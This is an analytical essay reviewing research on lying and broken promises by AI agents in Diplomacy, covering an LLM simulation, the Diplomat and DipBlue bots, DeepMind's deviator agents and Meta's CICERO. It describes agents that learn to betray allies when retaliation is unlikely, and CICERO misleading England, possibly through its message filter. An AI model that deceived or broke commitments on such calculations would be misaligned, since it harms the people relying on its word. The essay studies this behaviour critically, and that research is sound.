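*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents did have something to lose. It put 20 agents, all run by the language model gpt-5-mini, into a game of up to 40 turns. Each agent had about five neighbours, built up industry and armies, and could attack a neighbour to seize its industry. Industry and armies used up a shared resource, and everyone lost if it ran out. An agent won by surviving to the end or by eliminating all the others.

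In some runs, agents could tell their neighbours whether they would attack next turn, and whom. These declarations helped the group as a whole, cutting the share of runs in which the resource ran out from 40 to 7 per cent. But individual agents did worse, with survival falling from 65 to 35 per cent and attacks rising from 303 to 334 per run.

In the runs with declarations, the researchers then told some groups that lying was allowed, and showed some groups how truthful each neighbour had been so far.

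| Lying explicitly allowed? | Record of neighbours' truthfulness? | Shared resource left | Agents surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40% | 26% |
| Yes | No | 46% | 40% |
| No | Yes | 54% | 32% |
| Yes | Yes | 61% | 47% |

The resource ran out in 13 per cent of runs without the record and in none with it. Survival was also higher in groups that were allowed to lie, but the researchers gave or withheld permission for a whole group at once, so the table doesn't show whether the agents that lied outlived the honest ones beside them. That would require comparing liars and truth-tellers within the same run.

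Few of the false declarations were betrayals. Bhandary and colleagues counted any mismatch between a declaration and the next turn's action as a lie, including an honest change of plan. By that measure, 44 per cent of declarations were false without permission to lie and 65 per cent with it. Nearly all of these were threats that an agent didn't carry out, or attacks on a different neighbour from the one it had named. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4 to 2 per cent of declarations. When agents could see their neighbours' records, they betrayed them even less often, but made false declarations about as often overall.

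## Tests with programmed Diplomacy agents

Programs that play Diplomacy, usually called bots or agents, let researchers compare a liar with the honest agents around it, a comparison missing from the simulation by Bhandary and colleagues. A researcher can give two agents the same skill at moving units, let only one break its promises, and run hundreds of games to see which wins more often.

In *Challenges in Multi-Player Gaming by Computers*, Loeb describes a Diplomacy program developed at Bordeaux and reports learning much more from games between machines than from games against people. A program may beat a person because it has improved, or because the person was tired or overconfident. Researchers can repeat games between machines and change one thing at a time. But an average program wins only about one seven-player game in seven, so Loeb estimates that proving an improvement takes three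 or four times as many games as it would with two players.

The drawback of these tests is that agents respond to betrayal only as programmed. Whether breaking promises benefits an agent depends heavily on how its victims can respond.

### Diplomat's agreements with people

Loeb repeats a legend that a program played in the first postal game of Diplomacy, in 1963, and lasted until the game year 1903. He considers Diplomat the first serious attempt at a Diplomacy program. Researchers at the Hebrew University developed it over three years and presented it in 1989. Unlike most later agents, it played against people.

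Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann's *Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations* describes how Diplomat bargained. The agent used a formal language with four kinds of message: declarations, questions, suggestions and answers. A suggestion could be general, such as an offer from England to France to cooperate against Germany. It could also be detailed, as when Turkey proposes to Russia that Turkey attack Serbia with Russia's help and that Russia's army in Warsaw move to Galicia.

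Diplomat judged general suggestions with a quick rule and kept talking if there was any chance of profit. For a detailed suggestion, it searched for complete plans that fitted the proposal, estimated what each side would gain, and compared the plans with its other options. Once the two sides had settled a detail, Diplomat treated it as still agreed until the partner said otherwise or acted against it. The researchers had found that human negotiators do the same.

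Diplomat could break its agreements. Its loyalty was an adjustable "personality" trait, like its aggressiveness and willingness to take chances, and could change during a game. It also estimated its partners' loyalty from their moves and messages to judge whether they would keep an agreement. Kraus and Lehmann's *Diplomat, an agent in a multi agent environment* describes the program as having to choose intermediate goals and then either explain them to potential allies or hide them.

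Kraus and colleagues tested Diplomat over 100 seasons and concluded that it played better than an experienced player. Many opponents couldn't tell which player was the program, which the researchers attributed partly to its breaking agreements as people do. A later paper on the program, *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995), describes the ability to keep or break promises as essential to good play.

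These results don't show whether the broken agreements helped. The loyalty trait would have allowed a good experiment in which a loyal Diplomat and a disloyal one each played many games, but the 1989 evaluation didn't include that comparison. One hundred seasons is also only 50 game years, or about five ten-year games, which is far too few to separate skill from luck.

Kraus and colleagues also examined 63 agreements that Diplomat had signed. Diplomat correctly predicted whether its ally intended to keep the agreement in 92 per cent of them, or about 58. How much skill this shows depends on how often allies kept their word. If they did so 58 times out of 63, a program that always predicted loyalty would have scored just as well.

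### DipBlue and the price of trust

Most later bots played one another on shared software. *DipBlue*, by Ferreira, Lopes Cardoso and Reis, describes several that negotiated. BlabBot offers peace to everyone at the start, then betrays its allies one by one as they become inconvenient, usually choosing the strongest. SillyNegoBot did well against DumbBot, a simple bot that never negotiates, but was too naive when others betrayed it. The Bordeaux program kept a table of relations between the players to identify likely traitors.

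DipBlue, their own bot, also opens by offering peace to everyone. It then proposes alliances against the strongest player it isn't allied with and asks allies to support its moves. It keeps a trust score for each opponent, starting at 1. The score rises when the opponent keeps agreements or is near DipBlue but doesn't attack, and falls when the opponent attacks or betrays it. An attack by a trusted ally lowers the score more than the same attack by a known enemy.

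DipBlue then uses the score to lower the value of attacks on trusted players and raise the value of attacks on distrusted ones. Suppose it divides the value of an attack by its trust in the target, and that an attack on Germany is worth 10 and an attack on Turkey 8. If DipBlue trusts both equally, it attacks Germany. If Germany's score is 2 and Turkey's is 1, the attack on Germany counts for only 5, so DipBlue attacks Turkey. But if Germany later leaves its home centres empty and the attack becomes worth 20, it counts for 10 and DipBlue betrays its ally.

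DipBlue therefore has no rule for or against keeping its agreements. It may accept a deal while relations are good and give it little weight if they worsen. DipBlue is less likely to betray an ally with a good record, but may still do so.

Ferreira and colleagues tested nine line-ups over 70 games each and compared average finishing places. Seven equal players would average fourth. A basic version of DipBlue that neither negotiated nor tracked trust averaged 4.3 against six DumbBots. The table shows the full version's results, with DumbBots filling the remaining seats.

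| Partner able to negotiate | What the partner did | DipBlue's result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.63, slightly worse than the basic version |
| "Slave" | Accepted every request and followed it where possible | Better than the basic version |
| "Naive" | Made deals but couldn't detect a broken one | Best result of all nine line-ups |
| A second DipBlue | Detected betrayals and could also commit them | Better than the basic version, worse than with Naive |

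DipBlue had nobody to negotiate with when it played against six DumbBots. Its poor results in those games may mean that tracking trust did harm, since it made DipBlue more hostile to neighbours who had attacked it, and bots did better when their enemies were far away. The results may also be due to chance. If a bot is equally likely to finish in any place, its average over 70 games will typically vary by about a quarter of a place in either direction, and the gap between 4.3 and 4.63 is only a third of a place.

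The last two rows make the more interesting comparison. Naive finished worse alongside DipBlue than the basic version did without any negotiation, while DipBlue had its best result. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that betrayal helps the traitor when the victim can't detect it, but that getting caught hurts the traitor.

I expect that to be true, but the test doesn't isolate it. Replacing Naive with a second DipBlue changes two things, because the new partner both detects betrayals and commits them. A test with a partner that detected betrayals but never committed any would have settled the question. Betrayal also doesn't fully explain why DipBlue did better with Naive than with Slave, since Slave followed every instruction and apparently couldn't punish anyone either.

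Some line-ups also provided much less evidence than one would expect from 70 games. DipBlue makes no random choices, so when seven copies played one another, every game was the same. When two DipBlues faced five copies of the basic version, games differed only in which two powers the DipBlues received. There are 21 such pairs, so the 70 games included at most 21 different ones. Results also depended heavily on the power played. Across the tests, bots won 0.36 per cent of games with the weakest power and 44.5 per cent with the strongest, whereas the range for people in tournaments was about 7 to 16 per cent.

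*The Challenge of Negotiation in the Game of Diplomacy*, by De Jonge and colleagues, reports on the 2017 and 2018 rounds of a competition for negotiating agents. No entry did significantly better than a baseline agent that didn't negotiate. The paper's experiments also showed that coalitions and coordinated moves matter in the game, so good deals existed, but the entrants' programs failed to find or agree on them.

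### How DeepMind's agents made deals

A team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had more success. In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) summarise an experiment they published with six colleagues in *Nature Communications*. The team gave agents that already played no-press Diplomacy a way to make contracts about their orders.

A contract limits what a player may do. For example, it can forbid a player's army in Ruhr from entering Burgundy and require that player's unit in Piedmont to move to Marseilles. A contract between two players can restrict both.

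The agents made contracts under two protocols. In the Mutual Proposal Protocol, a contract takes effect if both players propose it. In the Propose-Choose Protocol, players first make offers and then choose among them. Under both protocols, an agent judges whether a contract is worth having by simulating the next turn with the contract in place and estimating how well each side would do. It runs many simulations because the other players might do many different things.

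Among contracts that benefit both sides, the agent looks for what game theorists call the Nash bargaining solution. It calculates how much each player would gain compared with having no deal, multiplies the two gains, and prefers the contract with the largest product. The figures below are invented.

| Contract | Austria's chance of winning | Germany's chance of winning | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
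| No deal | 14% | 14% | – |
| A | 20% | 15% | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| B | 17% | 17% | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| C | 22% | 13% | Germany would lose by agreeing |

Contract A adds seven percentage points for the two sides combined and contract B adds six, but B has the larger product. The rule favours deals in which both sides gain substantially, so each has a reason to accept.

The team called the first agents with this ability Baseline Negotiators. Their contracts were binding, so they couldn't cheat. Under both protocols, they won significantly more often than the agents that couldn't communicate. The two kinds of agent differed only in the ability to negotiate, so this is good evidence that the deals helped.

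### What happened when some agents could cheat

The researchers then removed the obligation to obey contracts for some agents, which they called deviators. A Simple Deviator agrees to a contract, then chooses its orders as if it had not. A Conditional Deviator also breaks contracts, but it chooses its best orders on the assumption that everyone else who signed will obey.

The position around Warsaw shows the difference. Suppose Austria has a contract to support the German attack from Prussia, and Germany has promised to make that attack. If Austria is a Simple Deviator, it chooses its order as though there were no contract. It might move to Silesia, hold, or even support the attack if that happened to suit it. A Conditional Deviator takes into account that the German army is going to Warsaw and therefore can't block Silesia. A contract is useful to it partly because it shows where the victim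 will be weak.

Simple Deviators beat the Baseline Negotiators significantly, and Conditional Deviators beat them overwhelmingly. The team measured this with the deviator advantage, the ratio of a deviator's win rate to a negotiator's. A ratio of 1 means that the two kinds of agent win equally often. If one deviator played six negotiators and had an advantage of 1.5, it would win 20 per cent of games and each negotiator about 13 per cent.

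This result counts against honesty less than it appears to, because the Baseline Negotiators had no response to a broken contract. A deviator could cheat them without losing the benefit of later deals, which puts the threshold at zero in the earlier calculation for two allies. Few human players ignore broken agreements in this way, and even Ohlman's true blue player guards against allies.

### Refusing to deal, and hitting back

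The team next built agents that kept their contracts but reacted when others broke theirs. A Binary Negotiator stops communicating with any agent that has broken a contract with it. A Sanctioning Agent goes further and changes its goals so that it tries to make the contract-breaker do worse.

| Pairing | Which won more often |
|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiators and non-communicating agents | Baseline Negotiators, significantly |
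| Simple Deviators and Baseline Negotiators | Simple Deviators, significantly |
| Conditional Deviators and Baseline Negotiators | Conditional Deviators, overwhelmingly |
| Conditional Deviators and Binary Negotiators | The deviators' advantage was smaller than against Baseline Negotiators |
| Conditional Deviators and Sanctioning Agents | Sanctions reduced the advantage dramatically |
| Learned Deviators and Sanctioning Agents | Learned Deviators, slightly |

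Bachrach and Kramár call refusing to deal with a deviator a mild reaction. The deviator keeps whatever it took and loses only future contracts with its victim, who loses them too. A sanction also threatens the deviator's existing position, so it can make a breach unprofitable even when the deviator has little further use for the victim's help.

Every deviator has at least one victim who knows exactly what the contract required and can read the orders. A victim with enough units left can therefore carry out these punishments alone, whereas the theories of community punishment discussed earlier depend on bystanders learning of a betrayal and caring about it.

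Sanctioning another player usually leaves the punisher worse off, but Loeb's mathematics explains why a player who can't win may be an exception. In a game with three players, unlike one with two, that player may still be able to choose which of the others wins, and so can punish one of them without giving up any chance of winning.

Loeb demonstrates this with Nim, in which players take turns removing any number of stones from one pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Suppose Austria, Germany and Turkey play in that order, and Austria faces one pile of one stone and another of two. If Austria takes the single stone, Germany takes the other two and wins. If Austria takes one stone from the larger pile, each pile has one left, so Germany must take one and Turkey wins by taking the last. Austria can't win, but its move decides whether Germany or Turkey does.

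Such positions are not rare. Imagine a large random game for three players, with two possible moves at every step, and let a be the chance that a particular player can force a win from a given position. The chance that nobody can is then 1 − 3a. It also equals the chance that neither move gives the player whose turn it is a forced win, (1 − a)², minus the chance that both moves give a forced win to the same opponent, 2a². Setting (1 − a)² − 2a² equal to 1 − 3a gives a = a², so a must be 0 (it can't be 1, since three players can't all be certain to win). In almost every position, then, the result depends on somebody's preferences.

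Diplomacy isn't a random game and its players move simultaneously, so the calculation is only suggestive. Still, it qualifies Prosnitz's advice to cripple the victim. A crippled Germany may have no hope of winning but still have enough units to decide whether Austria or Turkey wins. Loeb, like Calhamer, observes that many losing players turn on whoever they blame, and by then they have nothing to lose by taking revenge.

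### When the learned deviator broke its word

The strongest test of sanctions was the Learned Deviator, an agent that played Sanctioning Agents over multiple games and adjusted its behaviour to get round the punishment. It learned to break a contract only when the immediate gain was high enough and the other agent's ability to retaliate was low enough. It kept more than 99.7 per cent of its contracts, and its occasional violations late in the game gave it a slight advantage.

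Decades earlier, Calhamer, Hazelton and Prosnitz had advised human players to apply much the same tests, checking that the gain was large and that the victim couldn't retaliate. The agent arrived at these tests by trial and error, with no human advice about honour or reputation.

The earlier condition for keeping faith helps explain the timing. In the table, as before, the alliance is worth half a centre per turn, and a traitor loses a quarter of a centre per turn if the victim sanctions.

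| Chance of a further turn (d) | Gain needed if the victim refuses to deal | Gain needed if the victim sanctions | Extra protection from sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 centres | 6.75 centres | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 2 centres | 3 centres | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

When many turns remain, the threat of sanctions makes most betrayals unprofitable. Near the end of the game it deters almost nothing, because the victim has hardly any turns left to carry it out. A victim that has lost most of its units can't do much even earlier in the game. Harsher sanctions would move the point at which cheating becomes worthwhile, but there would still be such a point.

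The result gives some support to both views of honesty. In favor of the view held by Meta's team and the true blue players, an agent that was free to cheat, and had every opportunity to learn how, kept its word almost all the time and gained only slightly from breaking it. But that slight gain also supports advocates of the well-timed betrayal. An agent that played among Sanctioning Agents and kept every contract would presumably win about as often as they did, so even a slight advantage suggests that perfect honesty was not quite the best strategy.

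I think the older view is slightly better supported on this point, though with a much lower rate of betrayal than its human advocates recommend. An agent that makes 50 contracts a game and breaks fewer than 0.3 per cent of them would break at most one every six or seven games. Under Prosnitz's allowance of 5 per cent, it could break two or three every game.

However, the 99.7 per cent figure gives equal weight to every contract, so a promise to stay out of a province that the agent never wanted to enter counts as much as a promise that decides the game. A Learned Deviator is most likely to cheat when an ally has left three home centres empty in the last years of a game, so the average is a poor guide for that ally to how honest the agent will be next turn.

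In the experiment, Conditional Deviators did extremely well against agents that tolerated cheating. Learned Deviators became honest because their opponents sanctioned them, and they stayed honest only where those sanctions could affect them. For these agents, the claim by Meta's team that lying is a poor strategy would depend on how the victims respond.

### Who keeps the punishers honest?

The Sanctioning Agents described so far were programmed to always keep their contracts and always punish agents that broke theirs. The DeepMind team also looked at what might happen if Sanctioning Agents could learn to do otherwise.

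A Sanctioning Agent that can break contracts is as tempted as any other agent to do so late in the game. It also has a reason to stop sanctioning, because punishing a breach doesn't undo the damage, and spending more units on the traitor may worsen its own result. In such cases, each agent would do better in the current game by not punishing the breach. But if they all learn to do this, deviators go unpunished and cheating becomes worthwhile again. Bachrach and Kramár conclude that these pressures can gradually erode cooperation.

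They suggest that agents may need to meet repeatedly across several games, or to have a system of trust and reputation. Either would let an agent benefit later from punishing another, as Yvain hoped to benefit from his revenge on Turkey. An agent whose grudges end with the game gets no such benefit, so its programmer has to commit it to punishing anyway.

Goff's advice that revenge is useless for winning looks right for a single player who has already been betrayed, but wrong for players as a group, because the expectation of revenge keeps a Learned Deviator to its contracts. If every player followed the advice strictly, and never even refused the traitor another deal, they would be in much the same position as the Baseline Negotiators.

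### What contracts leave out

Programmed contracts make honesty easy to measure, but they leave out most of what Diplomacy players say to one another. DeepMind's agents could propose and accept restrictions on orders, but they couldn't lie about their motives, invent gossip about a third player, explain why they refused a deal, or warn a victim of a coming attack. The experiment therefore didn't test Goff's argument for admitting attacks or Berch's technique of reporting remarks he never heard.

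A contract also removes doubt about whether anyone broke a promise. Because it specifies the order, Germany can check that Austria gave that order even if the attack on Warsaw failed. Two people who have only talked about "working together in the east" may sincerely disagree about what they promised. Some would then punish an innocent ally, and a clever traitor could often claim a misunderstanding, so sanctions would probably deter betrayal less.

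The experiment measures broken promises rather than lies. A Conditional Deviator picks its orders after making its contracts, so it may not have decided to cheat when it agreed to them. By the same standard, any promise CICERO broke after changing its plans would count as a deviation, even if CICERO had meant to keep it.

Finally, no people took part in these tests. People may forgive a charming opponent, as Sharp forgave Doubleday, or decide that the traitor is now their most useful ally, which a Sanctioning Agent doesn't do. They may also punish more fiercely than a program would, or punish the wrong person. Diplomat did play against people, and broke agreements with them, but its tests didn't compare the results of breaking promises with those of keeping them.

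## What games played by people and by CICERO show

Websites have kept the orders and messages from thousands of Diplomacy games between people. Researchers have used these records to count how often players attack their allies and how often they lie. They have found it much harder to tell whether attacking allies or lying helps players win.

### How often friends turn on each other

*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) studied 249 games from two websites, containing about 145,000 messages. A season lasted nine days on average, so these players had far more time to talk than CICERO's opponents did. The researchers judged relationships by the players' orders, counting two players as friends if each had supported the other's units and the friendship had lasted at least three seasons. They called it a betrayal if the friendship then ended in at least two hostile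 acts, such as an invasion or support for the friend's enemy.

Friends became enemies about five times as often as enemies became friends. A friendship of two seasons had a 35 per cent chance of ending, while pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more still had a 23 per cent chance of betrayal. Geography may explain some of that difference. Neighbours with an awkward border are likely to fall out early, so the pairs who stay friends for longer tend to be more compatible.

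Betrayers gave slight hints of what was coming. On average, they wrote more cheerfully than their victims and said less about future plans. Shortly before the attack they became even more cheerful but less polite, while the victims became more polite and made more requests. Such clues are very little protection, because a statistical model using them could tell friendships that would end in betrayal from lasting ones only 57 per cent of the time, when guessing would have been right 52 per cent of the time.

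The victims did no better than chance at predicting betrayal, but the method guaranteed that result. A player who foresees an attack usually stops helping the attacker and guards the border, so the attack may never happen. The study therefore covers mainly surprise betrayals and can't show how many others players prevented. The orders also don't show whether an attacker lied or openly announced the attack. Niculae and colleagues didn't compare the final results of betrayers with those of players who stayed loyal.

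### Players who labelled their own lies

*It Takes Two to Lie* studied 12 games in which players sent messages through a chat program that delivered each one only after the sender had marked it as true or a lie. The recipient then marked whether they believed it. Deliberate omissions counted as lies. The players ranged from beginners to some of the best online, and the average player had played more than 50 games before. Anyone who finished a game earned at least $40, and winning brought another $24, which players shared in a draw. A $10 bonus for the player with the most successful lies may have encouraged a little extra lying.

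Players marked 842 of their 17,289 messages as lies, according to a later count in *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). That is just under 5 per cent, the same rate Prosnitz recommended, although he was counting dealings rather than messages. It comes to about ten lies per player per game, five times the limit Goff set himself in 2009, but a single deception may take several messages.

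Recipients caught only 42 of 207 lies, or 20 per cent, in two games that the researchers set aside for testing. The paper also states that people spot 93.9 per cent of lies, but its own counts contradict this. Recipients weren't especially trusting, since in nine other games they suspected 566 messages, almost as many as the 591 that senders had marked as lies. But they often suspected the wrong ones. They did better when a liar was specific. Half of the lies that both the players and the researchers' software caught contained the word "support".

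Wongkamjan, Wang and their co-authors sorted the 842 lies by keyword. About a third contained words such as "move", "attack" or "support". A few were false excuses, false declarations of loyalty or concealed information, and more than half fitted no category. Sorting by keyword is crude, but it suggests that many lies resemble Sharp's false motives or Berch's gossip, which players can't detect from the orders.

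The same researchers built a lie detector that combines the wording of a message with CICERO's evaluation of the position. It estimates how attractive an offer looks, and how much the recipient would lose and the sender would gain if the sender did something else. Among 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies, it caught 19 of the lies and raised one false alarm. The false alarm was over Germany's promise not to interfere with a Russian attack, which Germany kept even though it could have gained by breaking it. The detector caught roughly the same share of lies as the players had, with far fewer false accusations. So a player who can't judge an ally by tone may do better to work out what the ally would gain by lying. This works less well for vague statements, since two-thirds of the lies the detector missed contained no clear proposal about moves.

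### Did the best liars win?

The researchers recorded both lies and supply centres, but they linked the two only by describing a few games. In one, the player of Italy won the prize for the most successful lies. He falsely assured Turkey of peace in 1901, used a false offer of a long alliance to deal with England and France, and later persuaded England to betray Germany. When his relationship with Germany broke down, he told Germany that he had a reputation in the hobby for sincerity. He marked that message as a lie, and Germany believed it.

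After about seven game years, Italy also betrayed Austria, his most loyal ally. By his own account, Russia had promised to back him and England had claimed to want him to win outright, but both joined the others against him. He then proposed a five-way draw. The other players thought he meant it, and he eliminated Austria while they were expecting the game to end. He still didn't win outright, and after ten game years he and the other survivors shared the winners' money.

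Lying seems to have helped this player become the strongest on the board. The betrayal that should have won him the game helped him less, because it ended his best alliance and the remaining players had already agreed to resist him.

Other games turned out differently. An ambitious Russia broke two promises in a row and soon collapsed because nobody believed its excuses. In another game, a strong Austria honestly tried to win over Germany. Germany gained Austria's trust, partly by inventing a story about having been a Boy Scout in Maine, and Austria was soon out of the game.

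Comparing every player's lies with their final score would give better evidence than these stories, but the results would still be hard to interpret. Players who are about to win or about to be eliminated have strong reasons to lie. If winners lied more, this might only mean that a winning position creates opportunities to lie. Researchers would need to compare players who lied with players in similar positions who didn't, and 12 games contain few such pairs.

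### CICERO's league results

CICERO played 40 league games between August and October 2022. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it averaged 25.8 per cent of the points, against 12.4 per cent for its human opponents. An equal share would have been 14.3 per cent. CICERO ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants.

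Usernames were hidden and players had only five minutes to talk each turn, so opponents had little time to compare notes about a suspicious promise and no way to punish CICERO in a later game. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that they did not tell people which player was the program partly because a number of players in an earlier no-press experiment had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it.

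CICERO was largely honest and still scored twice as much as its opponents in short games among strangers, which should suit liars. This is good evidence that a strong player can do well in such games without deliberate lies. It doesn't show that lying would have lowered CICERO's score, and CICERO was also less dependable than the word "honest" suggests.

### The promises CICERO broke

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) found several broken promises in transcripts of CICERO's games. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone moved there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany they were ready to attack. In the same game, it agreed with England on a demilitarised zone, then quickly suggested to Germany that they attack England. CICERO finished with more than twice as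 many centres as the runner-up.

Park and colleagues think the deception helped CICERO win. England's misplaced trust probably did help, but a program that strong might have won anyway. Park and colleagues also chose their examples to show that deception occurred, so we can't tell from them how often CICERO broke its word or how often doing so hurt its play.

Meta's team had explained such cases in 2022 by saying that CICERO sent messages sincerely and sometimes changed its plans afterwards. The program's design makes this believable in many cases. Brown and colleagues describe running each opponent's conversation on a separate machine. New messages from that opponent interrupted the machine, but messages from others didn't, so a message to England could be slightly out of date if CICERO had just arranged something with Germany.

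CICERO's promises about later turns were even less connected to its plans, because it planned only its moves for the current turn. For later turns, another model predicted what a person might intend, and CICERO based its messages on that prediction. If it proposed keeping a border empty next year, it was imitating the kind of plan people make, and nothing committed it to carrying the plan out.

Park and colleagues reply that CICERO can't have changed its mind about the North Sea promise, because it approached England only after making its plan with Germany. They call the deception premeditated. This is a serious problem for Meta's explanation, but CICERO didn't reason about its conversations beyond the current turn, so it is hard to see how it could have planned a longer deception.

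CICERO's message filter may explain what happened. When the stakes were high enough, CICERO wrote eight draft messages, estimated how the recipient would respond to each, and discarded the three that would leave it worst off. A draft that encouraged England to lower its guard would be less likely to be discarded than a frank one. CICERO could therefore mislead people repeatedly without ever deciding to lie. The transcripts contain its messages but not its plans, so we can't tell from them whether this happened in the North Sea case.

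Whether a broken promise was sincere when it was made matters little to the victim. In another game CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia after agreeing not to. The Russian player asked why, and added that CICERO was now "just obviously a threat to everyone". CICERO answered that it had expected Russia to betray it. Even if CICERO had meant its promise, the Russian player had seen only that it made one and then attacked.

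Suppose Russia has two possible allies who each keep nine promises in ten. One lies the tenth time, while the other means every promise but sometimes changes its mind. If both break their promises in the same situations, Russia needs the same number of units on the border against either. The sincere ally is safer only if its broken promises do less harm. CICERO changed its plans when it found a better move, and attacking an ally is most attractive when the ally has left its centres empty. CICERO was therefore likely to break its promises at much the same moments as a player who lied deliberately.

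### How much CICERO would give up to keep its word

CICERO did have some reluctance to depart from what it had said. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, it chose the move a with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 × ln τ(a).

Here u(a) is the share of the final score that CICERO expects after the move, and τ(a) is the estimated chance that a person would make that move after the same conversation. If CICERO has promised to support an attack, τ is higher for the support order because people usually keep such promises.

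Suppose that, after Austria promises to support Germany in Warsaw, people would give the support 100 times as often as they would move to Silesia. The promised order then gets an advantage of 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014, so CICERO will break the promise if moving to Silesia raises its expected score by more than 1.4 percentage points. If people would keep the promise only ten times as often as they would break it, a gain of more than 0.7 points is enough. By comparison, in the earlier scoring example, taking one centre from an ally immediately added about four points to a player's share under sum-of-squares, the scoring system CICERO's league used.

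This discourages CICERO from breaking its word for a trivial gain, which Prosnitz and Goff advise against. But the advantage given to a promised order doesn't depend on how useful the ally will be later. It is no smaller in 1908, when the ally has no future help left to offer, than in 1901. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO didn't model how its messages might affect its relationships over the rest of the game.

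CICERO learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself while staying close to how people play. Its evaluations took recent orders into account, so it could learn that attacking a neighbour tends to start a war. But the evaluation model didn't receive any messages, so it gave an attack on Germany the same value whether or not CICERO had promised peace. CICERO therefore wasn't giving up gains now in order to be trusted more later.

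People may still have trusted CICERO, as they might trust someone who tells the truth out of habit. Some evidence suggests that talking helped. Brown and colleagues compared the orders CICERO gave in the league with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before any conversation. After talking, CICERO and the other players supported each other's units more effectively. However, pairs of human players coordinated even better, so unusual skill at forming alliances is unlikely to explain why CICERO beat them.

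### Twenty-four games against people who knew

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games in which people knew they were facing a program. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of CICERO took the other seats. Players had ten minutes to talk on each turn, and games typically ended after 14 turns. People entered their planned moves before each round of talks, and they marked their own lies and any messages from others that they thought were lies.

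CICERO won 20 of the games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. It won from about 20 per cent of its seats, while people won from about 6 per cent of theirs. CICERO also averaged more centres than people did with each of the seven powers.

The researchers used software to find promises about moves and compare them with the orders players gave. They counted a player as persuaded if the player's final orders included a move that someone had suggested and that the player hadn't originally planned.

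| Sender and recipient | Messages | Sender marked as lies | Recipient suspected | Promises broken, per 100 messages | Attempts to persuade that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 2% | 7% | 1.5 | 21% |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 5% | – | 1.2 | 9% |
| CICERO to person | 6,960 | – | 14% | 0.8 | 11% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | – | – | 0.6 | 7% |

CICERO broke fewer promises per message than people did, but people suspected its messages twice as often as they suspected one another's. People judged honesty poorly, as only five of the 162 messages they suspected from other people were lies. They also followed CICERO's suggestions about half as often as they followed each other's. These figures don't show that keeping more of its promises earned CICERO any extra trust. People may have discounted its messages because they recognised it as a program, or because it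 sometimes contradicted itself.

CICERO may not have seemed more reliable to its allies than a person. It broke fewer promises per message but sent about twice as many messages, so it still broke about 1.3 promises per game, against 1.4 for a person. These counts are rough. When experts checked a sample, only about half of the broken promises that the software had found were real, and it had missed nearly 30 per cent of the real ones. The software also couldn't recognise a false offer of alliance that mentioned no particular move.

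People lied to CICERO more than twice as often as they lied to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest this was because people believed it didn't hold grudges, which fits the idea that people are more honest with those who can punish them. Players became fairly good at telling which opponents were programs, especially if they had met CICERO before, but they still usually lost. This casts some doubt on the argument in The Conversation that anyone who recognised CICERO could easily have taken advantage of it. However, people were outnumbered in most games, and the study doesn't compare the results of those who lied to CICERO with the results of those who didn't.

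Copies of CICERO played a further 180 games against each other to test how much its messages mattered. In each game, three copies could send messages and four were silent. The three used ordinary language in a third of the games. In another third, only their messages about game actions got through, and in the rest they sent random messages taken from old games. Copies using the best kind of message gained only 0.2 centres more than those sending random ones, a difference that could easily have been chance, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres.

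Tactics clearly decided most of these games. But the messages all went to copies of CICERO, and Brown and colleagues had already found that talking more to CICERO barely changes the result. The improved coordination in the league suggests that messages could influence human opponents more. The 180 games make it likely that CICERO owed much of its success to its moves, but they don't show that its messages were useless against people.

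### Looking for a controlled comparison

Neither Bakhtin and colleagues nor Brown and colleagues describe a match in which people faced an honest version of CICERO and a lying one. The Reddit session did not test this either, so the only evidence left is Goff's statement to Vice.

To prepare CICERO's training data, the researchers used a lie detector to remove the 5 per cent of turns that seemed most deceptive. The detector estimated how likely the next turn's messages were to include complaints such as "you lied to me last turn". Removing these turns raised the labelling score from 93 to 97 per cent. This made it easier to tie CICERO's messages to its plans, but it doesn't show whether tying them to its plans won more games.

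The team also asked a Diplomacy expert to review messages from five games CICERO played against itself, including messages that a filter had blocked for contradicting its plans. The expert found no blocked contradiction that would have helped CICERO. This slightly supports Goff's claim, but the contradictions were mistakes by the language model, not deliberate lies.

In the most direct test, Brown and colleagues ran matches of 280 games in which one agent played six copies of another. Against opponents that imitated how people play and talk, CICERO did as well or better when its messages were not linked to its plans, or when its filters were removed, because these changes let it send more messages. Silent agents did badly, even when they were excellent tacticians.

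This is at most weak evidence against the claim that honesty improved CICERO's results, because the imitators hardly distinguished honest messages from chatter and so couldn't reward honesty. They responded to how much an agent wrote, with no visible effect from what it said. They had learned from human games that players who send many friendly messages tend to be friendly, and CICERO could exploit this by writing more.

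Testing whether lying affects CICERO's results against people would take many games. Suppose lying changed its average score by three percentage points, and its scores had a standard deviation of 20 points. Researchers would need about 700 games with a version that lies and 700 with one that doesn't to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. CICERO's 40 league games took 72 hours, so 1,400 games at the same pace would take about 2,500 hours, with six human opponents in every game.

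## What language models playing one another show

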